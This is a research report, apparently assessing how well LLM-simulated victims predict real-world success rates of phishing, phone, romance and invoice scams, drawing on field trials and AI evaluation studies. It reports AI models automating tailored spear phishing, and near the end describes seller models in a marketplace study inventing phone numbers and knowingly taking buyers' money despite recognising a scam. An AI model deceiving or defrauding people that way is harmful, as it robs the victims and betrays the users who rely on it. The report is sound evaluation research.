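0.05 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.02

0.90 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 0.43

The hijacked account succeeds about 20 times as often as the cold contact, although the two scored equally in the simulation. Nearly all of the gap arises because 18 times as many people pay attention to the message from the colleague's account.

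By this report's definition, the simulation overrates both attacks, the cold contact far more than the hijacked account. For the cold contact, it gets compliance exactly right but still produces 28 times the field rate. For the hijacked account, it underestimates compliance, but its 60% is still above the field rate of 43%.

When a simulated colleague complies 60% of the time, the simulation can't underrate the attack by much. If the model playing the colleague had been warier and complied only 20% of the time, the simulated rate would have been less than half the field rate. Yuan and colleagues' dialogues show that rates that low are common. So whether a simulation overrates or underrates an attack depends on the model playing the target as well as on the attack.

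### The eight types compared

The next table assumes a simulated target about as suspicious as an attentive person with the same brief, to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the model. A warier model would move every row towards underrating, and a more cooperative one towards overrating.

| Attack type | Expected direction | Dominant missing factor | Basis for the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
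| Bulk phishing | Overrates | Attention | Human evidence alone |
| Tailored phishing from a stranger | Overrates, but by less | Attention | Human evidence alone |
| Marketplace advance fee | Overrates | Verification channels and real money | Argument |
| Family-emergency call | Undetermined | Fear, against a call to the relative | Argument |
| Invoice and executive fraud | Undetermined | Authority and routine, against verification | Argument |
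| Romance or investment fraud | Undetermined | Time, which builds trust but loses targets | Human evidence on trust, argument on the rest |
| Help-desk impersonation | Undetermined | The pressure of a live call, against unanswered calls | Human evidence alone |
| Short request from a hijacked colleague's account | Underrates | Trust in the sender | Argument from human evidence about friends |

The rows run from the attack that simulation probably overrates most to the one it is most likely to underrate. The order of the four undetermined rows is little better than a guess.

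### Phishing by strangers

In the largest field trial of AI-tailored phishing, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. For employees with some public information online, small AI models running on the researchers' own hardware searched the web for each person's email address, summarised the results and wrote a tailored email. A senior researcher wrote another 100 tailored emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. The remaining employees received one of two generic messages.

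| Email | Number delivered | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, from a training template | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

The paper's 10.0% figure for the AI-tailored emails is calculated from emails sent. The table uses emails delivered, as the paper does for the other three.

Bulk phishing sends the same message to everyone, and a click rate of about 4% is low partly because many people never open the email. In Hydari and colleagues' data from another university, employees opened 35% of phishing emails. If the same share opened the generic emails here, about 11% of those who opened one clicked. A simulated click rate of 11% would then be accurate for people who open the email but would overstate the attack's overall click rate nearly threefold.

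Bulk attacks also tend to use well-known pretexts. ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) describes a test of scam phone calls, some of them supposedly from the US tax authority. Most recipients of those calls who completed a survey said they already knew that the authority doesn't make such calls. A language model's training data probably includes warnings about this scam, so a simulation may reproduce people's prior knowledge of it, but it can't reproduce their failure to open emails.

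The field rate for bulk phishing also varies between workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written generic emails drew click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. A simulation with a wary target could underrate an attack on one of those companies, so the first row of the table describes only a tendency.

Tailoring makes phishing more effective, but estimates of how much differ widely. Czybik and colleagues report that it almost tripled the click rate. But most of their generic emails went to employees with no public information, who may differ from the rest. Among employees who did have public information, generic emails drew click rates of 3.3% to 7.6% across subgroups, averaging about 6%. On this fairer comparison, AI tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. In Jan-Willem Bullée's earlier doctoral research, a personalised phishing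 email was 50% more effective, according to the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017).

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found a much larger effect in an early and often-quoted experiment, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, to receive one of four kinds of email. The click rate was 12% for a control email based on ordinary spam, 54% for one written by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when a person could correct the AI's work.

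Each group had only about 25 people, so the 95% confidence interval around 54% runs from roughly 35% to 72%. The participants had signed up for the study, stated their field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which gave them more reason than most people to open an unexpected message about research in their field. The German employees, by contrast, had been warned a week earlier that phishing tests were coming and told not to click. Heiding and colleagues also used a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 54% and 10%, though neither study can show how much each contributed.

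Some of Heiding and colleagues' participants may never have seen the email. Only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so the researchers suggest that the click rate among people who check their email is higher. They are probably right, but the 60 can't serve as the denominator for that rate, because everyone who clicked is included in the 60 by definition.

The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, cites an industry report that gives similar rates for real attacks, up to 54% for AI-enabled phishing operations and roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. The match may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, a result from a few dozen volunteers is being cited as the click rate of real criminal campaigns.

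The German trial is the better guide to an ordinary workplace, though its 10% rate is probably too low for people who haven't just received a warning. The researchers also exempted their emails from the spam filter, but this would hardly have raised the rate, because the university's filters caught only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested them. A simulation should still overrate tailored phishing, because even a tailored email from a stranger often goes unread. The error should be smaller than for bulk phishing if more people open a message with a relevant subject line.

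### Attacks through the workplace

The judgment that simulation underrates attacks from hijacked accounts rests on an analogy with the Indiana experiment, in which using a friend's name raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written phishing inside a large public university with roughly 9,000 employees, and Czybik and colleagues summarise the result as showing that AI can match human writers. But that study tested a mass mailing, which is weak evidence about a request from a close colleague. The judgment applies only to short requests sent to close colleagues. A generic notice to the whole organisation belongs nearer the top of the table.

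In invoice and executive fraud, the attacker poses as a supplier or a senior manager and asks an employee to send a payment or change bank details. *Engineered Persuasion* cites FBI complaint data in which business email compromise, which includes these frauds, has the highest median losses. Simulation leaves out several reasons a real employee might comply, which on their own would make its success rate too low. The request may look like the employee's normal work, and refusing the chief executive carries a risk that a simulated employee doesn't face. But large payments are also the requests people are most likely to check. The fraud succeeded at MacEwan University, where an employee changed the bank details, and failed at Ferrari, where an employee asked a question that only the real chief executive could answer. Simulation probably overrates the attack in companies that require a call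 to a known number before any such payment, and may underrate it where one person can approve the change alone. Estimating the average bias across companies would require data on how many have a call rule and follow it.

*Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, reports a field experiment on help-desk impersonation in which four students phoned 48 academic staff at the University of Twente. The callers claimed that the person's computer had a problem and asked them to download and run a program from an untrusted website. Of the 26 people who didn't recall receiving any warning material, 12 (46%) ran it. So did 1 of the 11 who recalled receiving a leaflet about scams one week earlier, and 6 of the 11 who recalled receiving it two weeks earlier.

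These people ran the program, so the 46% reflects the effect of any outside checks and second thoughts, which a simulated conversation usually leaves out. It doesn't account for failures to get someone's attention, because the researchers counted only staff who answered the phone. If half of the people called had not answered, the success rate among everyone called would have been 23%. With so few participants, the true rate among those who answer could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 65%.

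The effect of the leaflet is also uncertain. The researchers placed anyone who had forgotten the material in the group without a warning, so people who remember security advice may have ended up in the other groups. Still, the drop to 9% after one week suggests that a recent warning can have a large effect, like the reminder in Lu and colleagues' email experiments.

Other studies also find high rates among people who answer. AARP reports that Social-Engineer LLC, a consultancy, made test calls to more than 20,000 employees, and more than half of those who answered gave away compromising information. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the consultancy supplied the data. In *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson phoned 186 people recruited at a university, mostly students, and asked each for one piece of personal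 information. They had told the participants to expect a scam call within three months, but a "large fraction" still fell for it.

Harris and colleagues' method has two opposing biases. It understates the attack's success by counting a call as a failure if the participant's questions forced the caller far from the script, although a real fraudster or an AI system could have improvised an answer. It overstates success because the researchers called again up to five times and dropped anyone who never answered. Simulated help-desk calls are also biased in both directions, though to different degrees. The attacker model can improvise, but the target always answers, which overstates success, and feels none of the pressure of a live call, which understates it. Simulation therefore probably underrates this attack among people who answer the phone. Whether it also underrates the attack among everyone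 called depends on how many people answer.

### Attacks on people at home

A family-emergency call relies on fear, which a simulated target lacks, but a real target can often expose the story by phoning the relative. No experiment seems to have measured how often fear makes people comply or how often they check by phoning. The nearest evidence is in *Mixed Methods Analysis of Consumer Fraud Reports of the Social Security Administration* (DeLiema and Witt, 2021), which analysed reports about callers posing as the US pensions agency. Reports from people who had lost something contained significantly more emotional language than reports of failed attempts. Fear may have made those people comply, but the loss itself also gave them more to be upset about when they wrote the report. Even if fear was the cause, an official's threat differs from a plea on behalf of a grandchild. The evidence therefore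 doesn't show whether simulation overrates or underrates family-emergency calls.

In the marketplace advance-fee scam, the buyer writes first, so nearly all buyers are paying attention and the largest source of overrating in phishing hardly applies. Two other sources remain: the simulated buyer can't check whether the seller exists, and the delivery fee isn't real money. Squire also left out the creation of accounts and listings, so there was no real profile for the buyer to inspect and no platform that could remove the listing. The simulated buyers paid 61% of the time. To illustrate with invented figures, if 70% of real buyers went ahead after outside checks and 80% of those completed the payment, the field rate would be about 34%. That error is much smaller than the 28-fold error for the cold contact, but it would grow if real buyers were less willing than simulated ones to pay $70, as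 research on hypothetical payments suggests.

For romance and investment fraud, whether simulation overrates or underrates the attack can depend on which people the evaluator counts. In an invented example, a fraudster sends friendly messages to 1,000 strangers, 20 are still talking to him a month later, and four of those invest. The success rate is 0.4% of the people he contacted and 20% of those who stayed. A ten-turn simulation with a 5% success rate would overrate the attack by the first measure and underrate it by the second.

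The result also depends on who the targets are. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their single ordinary-user persona ignores differences in age, financial literacy and familiarity with technology. The seven-day WhatsApp experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* suggests that an AI can build the necessary trust, but it doesn't show how many strangers would stay that long or send money.

### Clicks, passwords and payments

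Field studies of phishing mostly count clicks, while simulations may count promises, disclosures or payments. Some of these outcomes are closer to a loss than others, so their rates are not interchangeable.

A click shows that the person opened the message and found it interesting or plausible enough to follow the link. Some people click to find out whether the message is genuine. In Heiding and colleagues' study, the link led to a survey, and in Czybik and colleagues' it led to a page of security advice. Neither study shows how many people would have typed a password on the next page. To get from clicks to stolen passwords requires another factor:

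P(enters password) = P(clicks) × P(enters password, given a click)

The password-entry rate for the German university's AI-tailored emails would have been about 5% if half of those who clicked had then entered a password, and about 1% if one in ten had.

A stolen password may also be useless if the login requires a second step, such as a code from the owner's phone. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second step because some employees will always click. Payments are different because the person usually knows that money is leaving their account and may have to answer their bank's questions first.

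The telephone scam that Bullée and colleagues imitated shows how far apart such figures can be. In their experiment, 46% of staff who remembered no warning ran the caller's program. They also report that 856 people complained to the Dutch Fraud Help Desk about the real scam in 2014, of whom 88 (10%) had paid. In the first nine months of 2015, 1,099 people complained and 154 (14%) had paid. The experiment and the complaints are not comparable, because the first covers academics who answered a call and the second covers people who chose to complain. But an evaluator who compared a simulated payment rate with the 46% would reach a very different conclusion from one who used the 10%.

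The 60% in the two-attack example is similarly ambiguous. If it is the share of simulated targets who agree to pay, its closeness to Heiding and colleagues' 54% means nothing, because their participants only clicked. A fair comparison needs the same final act and the same starting group, such as everyone contacted or only those who replied.

### Could the ranking still be right?

An evaluator might accept all of this and still defend simulation. If the errors cancel, the simulated success rate is accurate. Even if they don't, simulation might still rank attacks or models correctly, and the ranking is often enough to decide which attack or model deserves attention first.

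To test this, let m be the field rate divided by the simulated success rate, S, so that:

Field rate = m × S

The errors cancel when m is 1. The order of two attacks, A and B, requires less. If A scores higher in simulation, it also has the higher field rate as long as:

m(B) / m(A) < S(A) / S(B)

A uniform error therefore doesn't affect the ranking. If every attack's field rate were a tenth of its simulated rate, the order would still be correct. The ranking can be wrong when m differs more between attacks than their simulated scores do.

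In the two-attack example, m is 0.036 for the cold contact and 0.71 for the hijacked account, a ratio of about 20. A hijacked-account attack that scored 5% in simulation would then do as well in the field as a cold contact that scored 98%. The inputs are invented, but a large difference in attention between the two attacks is realistic. The objection is therefore weak when an evaluator compares attacks that differ in who seems to be writing, how the message arrives or how long the deception takes.

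It is stronger when everything except the attacker model stays the same. If two models write the same kind of email to the same kind of stranger, unread messages reduce both rates by a similar proportion, and m should be similar too. But m can still differ if the models use different tactics. In the marketplace study, Kimi's first place among the sellers depended partly on invented phone numbers that the buyer couldn't call.

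Some evidence from people suggests that predictions can rank attacks correctly even when they badly misjudge how often each one succeeds. According to CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a summary of Bullée's research, none of the academics in a survey said they would install software after a cold call, and 3% said they would hand their office key to a stranger. In his experiments, 40% of employees installed the software and 59% handed over the key. The academics' answers put the two attacks in the right order but underestimated their success rates by 40 and 56 percentage points. However, a random ordering of two attacks would be right half the time, and these predictions came from people, not models.

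Other evidence suggests that the order can change. In *Engineered Persuasion*, people said they would click more often as the emails included more details about their work. In the German trial, employees with the most public information clicked least, at 6.3%, compared with 12.7% for those with little and 12.1% for those with a moderate amount. Czybik and colleagues found that their models strayed further from the facts when given more information. The employees with long public profiles may also have been warier to begin with, since the groups weren't randomly assigned. The two studies show why an order found in one setting needs checking in another, though they don't prove that a survey gets the order backwards.

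Field studies can also produce different rankings. AI-written emails did as well as those by human experts in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, but less than half as well as hand-written ones in the German trial. The human experts in the first study wrote one email for their whole group, while the researcher in the second wrote a separate one for each person, and the two studies used different AI models. Each ranking of AI against humans therefore applies only to the model and the human effort that the study tested.

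A simulated target can also be too good at spotting fraud, in which case all the attacks may score close to zero. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious emails were, it flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails, including some that had fooled people. A model playing a busy employee might behave differently from one asked to judge suspicion. But if it let only a few attacks through, chance differences in wording could decide how the attacks ranked.

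Evidence that rankings hold would come from trying a varied set of attacks on both people and simulated targets, counting the same outcome, and comparing the two orders. A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an attack's two ranks and n is the number of attacks. ρ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a simulation ranked eight attacks correctly except that it swapped the most and least effective. Those two would each be off by seven ranks, so Σd² would be 98 and ρ would be about −0.17. Ranking the middle of the list correctly helps little if the simulation misplaces the extremes, which unread messages and trust in the sender are most likely to distort.

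The set of attacks would have to include strangers and familiar senders, and quick and slow requests. A set of only emails from strangers could produce a high correlation without testing the objection. The groups would also have to be large enough to rank the attacks reliably by their field rates. By the usual statistical standards, telling a field rate of 4% from one of 10% takes about 280 people per attack, but telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,800.

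Part of this work could use existing data. Organisations that run phishing tests already know how many employees clicked on each email, and an evaluator could give the same emails to simulated targets. *Engineered Persuasion* describes a precedent, the Phishing Email Suspicion Test, which compares people's ratings in the laboratory with what happened to emails in the field. The emails should not have appeared online, because a model may recognise published phishing emails from its training data, as Heiding and colleagues point out. This would settle the question only for email. Researchers can't ethically frighten people or take their savings, so for family-emergency calls and romance fraud the ranking may have to rest on indirect evidence.

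## Can the missing context be written into the simulation?

Only some of the missing context can be written into the simulation. Evaluators can give a simulated target an inbox it can ignore, a colleague it can ask and a record of last week's messages, which restores some of the choices a real person has. Describing stress or affection in the prompt is less reliable, because a model may respond to the description quite differently from how people respond to real stress or affection.

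### Describing the circumstances in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to add a deadline, a mood or a relationship to the persona prompt. This can address three of the missing elements (time pressure, emotion and shared history), but only by describing them in text that the model has to interpret.

In *VishBox v2*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate version for phone scams in which the caller poses as South Korean law enforcement. Their three victim personas differ in traits that affect susceptibility, such as financial literacy and personality. At each turn, the model playing the victim writes a reply and describes how the character understands the call and feels about it. The system then uses the emotions in the replies to estimate how vulnerable the victim has become.

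Across 571 simulated attempts, estimated vulnerability correlated more strongly with neutral, compliant replies (0.52) than with fearful ones (0.26), and it correlated negatively with angry replies (−0.51). Part of this pattern is built in, because the system infers vulnerability from emotion. Without a comparison group of real people, the figures show only how a model portrays victims.

### Rebuilding experiments on people

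*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence on whether such descriptions make models behave more like people. It rebuilds 12 classic experiments on reasoning, economic games and social behaviour. A language model helps extract each experiment's instructions, conditions and statistical tests from the published article, and researchers check the result. Models then take part in the experiment, answering trial by trial, and the software runs the original analysis on their answers.

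The benchmark has two scores. The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) measures whether people and models lead to the same conclusion about an effect. In its simplest form it is:

PAS = πₕπₐ + (1 − πₕ)(1 − πₐ)

Here πₕ is the probability that the effect exists given the human data, and πₐ is the same probability given the models' data. One of the 12 experiments concerns false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices. The human data make this effect almost certain (πₕ ≈ 1). If a model's answers give a πₐ of 0.13, the formula gives a score of 0.13, although the report prints 0.20 for this example. The full version of the formula also penalises effects in the wrong direction.

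The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) measures how closely the models' effects match the human ones in size. It is 1 when they match exactly and about 0 when they match no better than unrelated numbers would.

A successor, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), tested 45 hypotheses that came from the 12 experiments and had some support from later research on people. It ran ten models with four prompts each. The first prompt did not describe a participant, the second told the model to act as a human participant, the third added details such as age and occupation, and the fourth added a life story. Each combination of model and prompt produced 6,588 simulated participants.

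Where people had shown an effect, 50% of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Where the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the human size. If both percentages applied to the same set of comparisons, about 23% of the simulated results (0.50 × 0.46) would have had the right direction and roughly the right size. The best PAS (0.589) and the best ECS (0.292) both came from GPT-5 Nano, but with different prompts.

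One failure involves framing. People tended to choose a certain outcome when the wording emphasised gains and a gamble when it emphasised losses, but models often chose the certain outcome both times. Many scams threaten a loss, so a simulation whose target ignores this wording could give a wrong estimate of how well a threat works.

Richer prompts helped little. Telling the model to act as a human participant clearly improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and worsened it on another 15. Adding demographic details raised the average PAS by 0.034. Adding a life story left the average almost unchanged, as agreement improved on 15 hypotheses and worsened on 11. An evaluator who adds a paragraph about the target's difficult week can't assume the target's decisions will be more realistic.

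None of the 12 experiments involved fraud. The benchmark also leaves out studies that need physiological measurements or long training, so it gives little evidence about fear in the moment or trust that takes weeks to build. Several of the models were small, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. A current flagship might do better, though the first report found that larger models did not reliably match people more closely. But the experiments are famous and probably appear in the models' training data, which should have made them easier to reproduce than people's reactions to an unfamiliar scam.

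### An inbox, a clock and other work

A more ambitious remedy is to give the target other things to do, so that the deceptive message has to compete for attention. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* partly does this in its simulation of Enron employees. When the system activates an employee, the model reads the waiting messages and then replies, writes to someone new or does nothing.

The researchers compared the simulated email network with the real one. Extending each employee's history from one day to 32 improved some measures and worsened others. The error in how often correspondence ran in both directions rose from 0.28 to 0.44, compared with 0.17 for a randomly rewired network. Adding detailed professional profiles didn't reduce this error.

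In longer simulations, the simulated employees stopped opening new conversations and email traffic died away. To prevent this, the researchers had 10% of the accounts send real messages from the archive at scheduled times. The remaining employees then wrote too many emails, which the researchers suspect comes from training models to be helpful. So although a simulated target with an inbox can ignore a message, the model may still answer far more often than a person would.

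Models were also poor at deciding when to check their email. The researchers got better results with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes another more likely:

λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ αβe^(−β(t − tₖ))

Here λ(t) is the rate at which an employee becomes active at time t, and μ(t) is the usual rate for that hour of the week. The sum covers the employee's earlier activity, at times tₖ. Each earlier event raises the rate by an amount that depends on α and β, and β also sets how quickly the increase fades. The researchers estimated these values from real email. The error in the strength of the daily rhythm was 0.15 with this method, 0.36 when the model chose its own times and 0.58 when the system activated everyone every three hours.

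An evaluator would do better to simulate attention using records of when people read and answer email than by asking the model. These records can correct when the target replies and how often the target sees the message at all, but they don't make the model skim as a person with 30 unread emails would. The model can still process all 30 with much the same care.

An evaluator could give the target a limited number of actions and a second task with its own score, such as a spreadsheet, so that looking up a sender leaves fewer actions for the other work. But a model that skips the check to score higher on the spreadsheet is making a deliberate trade-off, whereas a hurried person may never notice that there is anything to check.

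Adding a budget has a similar limit. A balance of $300 and rent due on Friday give the model a reason to refuse a $70 fee, a reason that the buyers in Squire's marketplace study lacked. The model can take the rent into account, but it won't have to pay it. To test whether a simulated budget helps, researchers can check whether compliance falls as the requested amount grows, at about the same rate as it does among people.

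### Completing the act outside the chat

Simulations often treat agreement as success, as in the investment dialogue published by Yuan and colleagues. *From Trust to Compromise* (Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues, 2026) introduces PhishSim, a simulator that generates varied conversations over several turns. It counts a compromise only when the simulated victim completes a further step outside the chat, such as submitting login details on a malicious site. This addresses the last factor in the field-rate formula, whether the target carries the act through. It also guards against counting actions that a model's output reports but the model didn't take, which happened often with the payment agents tested by He and colleagues.

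Tewari and colleagues used the conversations to develop PhishGate, a defence that looks for manipulation tactics and scores the risk during a chat. In ambiguous cases, it retrieves information to check whether the story is consistent. Across four underlying language models, PhishGate identified attacks better than an existing real-time method, but the researchers say the results show brittleness as well as promise. These results concern attack detection and don't show that PhishSim's victims submit their details as often as people would.

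Steps outside the conversation, such as logging in to a website or making a payment, hinder a simulated victim less than a real one. The simulated victim has no real account to protect, and nobody interrupts it before it reaches the login page. An evaluator could add some obstacles, such as a form that fails on the first attempt or a bank page that requires a reason for the payment.

Even with real people, a completed form doesn't always mean that someone was compromised. Lain and colleagues couldn't tell whether employees had typed their real passwords into the simulated phishing pages because, for data protection reasons, the company didn't record this. Some employees may have entered nonsense, so the study may overstate how many gave their passwords away.

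### Someone to ask

Adding a telephone or a colleague to the simulation can give the target the missing way to verify claims. The target calls a number or sends a question, and another model or a fixed script answers. In Squire's marketplace study, for example, a call to an invented number could have gone unanswered.

A simulated target that can make phone calls might use them more often than a person would. Calling takes no time and carries no risk of embarrassment in a simulation, so a cautious model might check every request. Independent verification already appears as a strategy in about half of Yuan and colleagues' simulated dialogues. In the Better Business Bureau survey, only 26% of people who engaged with a scam and escaped had researched the offer. The two figures cover different frauds, but they suggest that giving the target a telephone could make a simulation underestimate an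 attack it had previously overestimated.

The evaluator also has to decide whether the colleague is at his desk, how long he takes to answer and whether he knows the truth. These choices could determine the result, so they should be based on data from real workplaces where possible. In some runs, the colleague should be on the attacker's side. In the Enron simulation, AI attackers succeeded more often when they used ties between employees and coordinated several hijacked accounts. Asking a second colleague doesn't protect the target if the attacker also controls that colleague's account.

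### Memory across simulated days

Memory lets a simulated target recall earlier promises and notice contradictions, which addresses both the missing past and the missing passage of time. In Chatterbox, the system that Spokoyny and colleagues built to engage real scammers, each of 37 personas has fixed facts about family, work, money and hobbies. Separate instructions govern behaviour, for example that the character is lonely and reveals more about itself over time. The system keeps the conversation's context for weeks, even when the scammer moves to another app.

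In Choi and colleagues' phone simulation, an attacker who is refused can call again, making up to five attempts in total, with guidance drawn from the previous attempt. This corrects a flaw in simulations that count the first refusal as a permanent failure.

Neither system shows whether a simulated target becomes attached as a person would. Chatterbox's instructions make its personas trusting from the first day, so a long conversation with one can't show how much trust the fraudster earned. An evaluator could test for attachment by leaving trust out of the instructions, making the same request on different days, and comparing the rise in compliance with the rise among people. The human data for that comparison don't exist yet, because participants in the seven-day WhatsApp experiment received the request only on the last day.

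### Training on records of what people did

The most ambitious remedy is to train the model on records of human behaviour, so that the evaluator doesn't have to describe everything that influences that behaviour. In principle, this could address all five absences and some simulator bias. Liu and colleagues list methods that train or adjust models using interviews, surveys and behavioural records, but their benchmark compared only prompts.

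The main obstacle is the lack of suitable records. Spokoyny and colleagues knew of no public or private collection of transcripts from long frauds. Choi and colleagues say transcripts of phone scams are hard to obtain because of privacy, ethics and police investigations. Even a complete transcript would omit the victim's circumstances, such as a child crying in the next room or a bill that made a quick profit tempting.

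Companies have large records of simulated phishing. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email. But a model could match that click rate by clicking at random 7% of the time. To learn when people click, it would need records that connect each decision with the person's workload, their history with the apparent sender and what they were doing at the time.

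### Does fooling a fraudster prove realism?

AI systems that pose as victims have to convince scammers, who don't want to waste time on fakes. According to Spokoyny and colleagues, scammers put in effort only after checking that the target has a consistent identity, a plausible daily life and some need they can exploit. One Chatterbox conversation lasted 28 days, and near the end the scammer wrote, "I'm very worried about you".

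Several projects have tried this outside the laboratory. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes itself as the first evaluation of a large deployment of language models that answer real scammers. *The Imitation Game* (2025) reports on a system that engaged 53 providers of illicit services across 98 Telegram groups. Those providers presumably expect customers, so engaging them is weaker evidence that a model can play a victim. The platform described in *Send to which account?* also supports human approval of replies, so people can improve the model's performance.

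A long conversation doesn't prove that the fraudster believed in the victim. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* models the fraudster as someone weighing two possible mistakes. Dropping a real victim loses a payment, while continuing with a fake wastes time and may expose a bank account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster thinks there is only a 20% chance that the target is genuine, expects £5,000 from a genuine one, and would lose £500 by exposing an account to a fake. Continuing is still worth £600 on average:

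0.2 × £5,000 − 0.8 × £500 = £600

Staying in the conversation can therefore be sensible even for a fraudster who strongly suspects a trap. Keeping a fraudster talking also doesn't take much realism. *Send to which account?* reports that an earlier chatbot called Lenny stalled phone scammers by repeating the same prerecorded clips.

The formal model also distinguishes genuine victims, who respond out of fear, confusion or compliance, from fake ones, who choose their replies to get information from the fraudster. A transcript may hide this difference, because a fake victim can sound frightened and hesitant for weeks even though nothing the fraudster says could make it pay. Chatterbox's longest conversations are good evidence that a model can keep up an identity, but they don't measure how often a person would have sent money.

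Asking experts to read transcripts leaves the same gap. Three South Korean police officers rated the realism of Choi and colleagues' scenarios at 4.11 out of 5 on average, though they noted repetitive wording and weaker threats than in real calls. In the same simulations, attackers who rushed from one stage of the story to the next succeeded about 4% of the time, compared with 52% for those who spent longer on each stage. The officers did not test whether real victims would react so strongly to a rushed story.

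A single transcript doesn't show how often its outcome occurs. Suppose one simulated target complies in 5% of conversations and another in 95%. Every conversation from both might sound like a real person, because some real people comply and others refuse. A reader who judged the transcripts one at a time could rate both targets as fully realistic, although at least one of the compliance rates must be far from that of real people.

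### Comparing changes as well as averages

A better test varies only one circumstance for both people and simulated targets and compares how much their compliance changes. It otherwise resembles the earlier two-by-two design. To test time pressure, researchers could ask volunteers to work through an inbox that contains a few harmless simulated phishing emails, without mentioning phishing beforehand. A randomly chosen half would have a tight deadline. Simulated targets would get the same inbox and task, with the deadline represented as the evaluator plans to represent it in later simulations. The same act, such as submitting a password supplied for the study, would count as compliance for both people and simulated targets.

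Suppose the results were as follows, with invented numbers:

| Group | Compliance without pressure | Compliance with pressure | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24% | 36% | 30% | +12 points |
| Simulated target A | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Simulated target B | 44% | 56% | 50% | +12 points |

Target A misses the whole effect of time pressure, though an evaluator who compared only the averages would conclude that it is perfectly realistic. It overstates the attack's effectiveness against people with time to spare and understates it against hurried people, by 6 points in each case. An evaluator relying on it would conclude that attackers gain nothing by creating a deadline, even though its transcripts might be full of remarks about being in a rush.

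Target B complies far too often but responds to pressure as people do. It would be better for testing whether a deadline helps an attacker, but not for estimating how many people would fall for the attack. The researchers should decide in advance whether to compare percentage points or odds, because the two can lead to different conclusions when the starting rates differ. Here, pressure multiplies people's odds of complying by 1.8 and target B's by 1.6.

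The mismatch between people and target A is:

(36% − 24%) − (30% − 30%) = 12 percentage points

Detecting a mismatch of this size by the usual statistical standards would take about 250 people in each condition, if each person makes one decision and the researchers run 2,000 simulated conversations per condition. More simulated conversations would reduce the uncertainty about that model and prompt but wouldn't show how another model behaves.

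The real effect of time pressure may be much smaller, perhaps the roughly three points implied by Jones and colleagues' results. Detecting a three-point change with only human participants would take about 3,600 people per condition if each made one decision. Having each person judge many emails, as Jones and colleagues did, would reduce that number.

Some human data for such tests already exist. *Engineered Persuasion* recorded how people's stated responses changed as the emails included more details about their work. Simulated targets could receive the same emails, matching job details and the same notice that the messages were simulated phishing. The comparison would be fair because both groups would be stating what they would do. However, it would be weak evidence about clicks in an ordinary inbox, which the study did not set out to estimate.

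It is also useful to know what doesn't change people's behavior. Jacobs and colleagues varied 26 warning signs of five types in their emails to Walmart employees, and preliminary survey results suggest that the type made no difference to clicking. If the full data confirm this, a simulated target that clicks far less on emails with one type of sign than on emails with another would be reacting to a difference that people overlook.

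A simulated target that responds realistically to a deadline could still respond unrealistically to a friend's name or a larger request, so each circumstance needs its own comparison with people. In Liu and colleagues' results, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the role-play prompt scored 0.62 for agreement with people on social psychology and 0.26 on economic games.

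## What may an evaluator conclude from a simulated success rate?

A simulated success rate can show that a model will go along with a scam and keep the conversation going. With the right design, it can also show that one model is better at this than another. It can't show what share of people would fall for the attack unless the evaluator also has data from people.

### Four claims that need different evidence

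The easiest claim to support is that the attacker model is willing to deceive, because this concerns only the model's behaviour, and even an unrealistic buyer can reveal whether a seller lies. Squire designed the marketplace study to measure willingness rather than ability, but the payments alone don't show that the seller was willing to deceive. The seller's instructions never mention a scam or say that the furniture doesn't exist, so a model that follows them isn't necessarily lying. The invented phone numbers are better evidence, and so are the 133 conversations in which the seller recognised a possible scam, usually in its private reasoning, and still took the buyer's money.

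Refusals are harder to interpret. Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations, but a model that complied 2.5% of the time could produce the same result by chance, and a different prompt might work far more often. Models that rarely refuse can also differ widely in how often they get paid. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT model never refused or warned the buyer, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so only seven times in 120 conversations. Buyers paid GPT 90 times and Sonnet 78 times, but they paid Opus only 25 times because it usually agreed to wait for payment until delivery.

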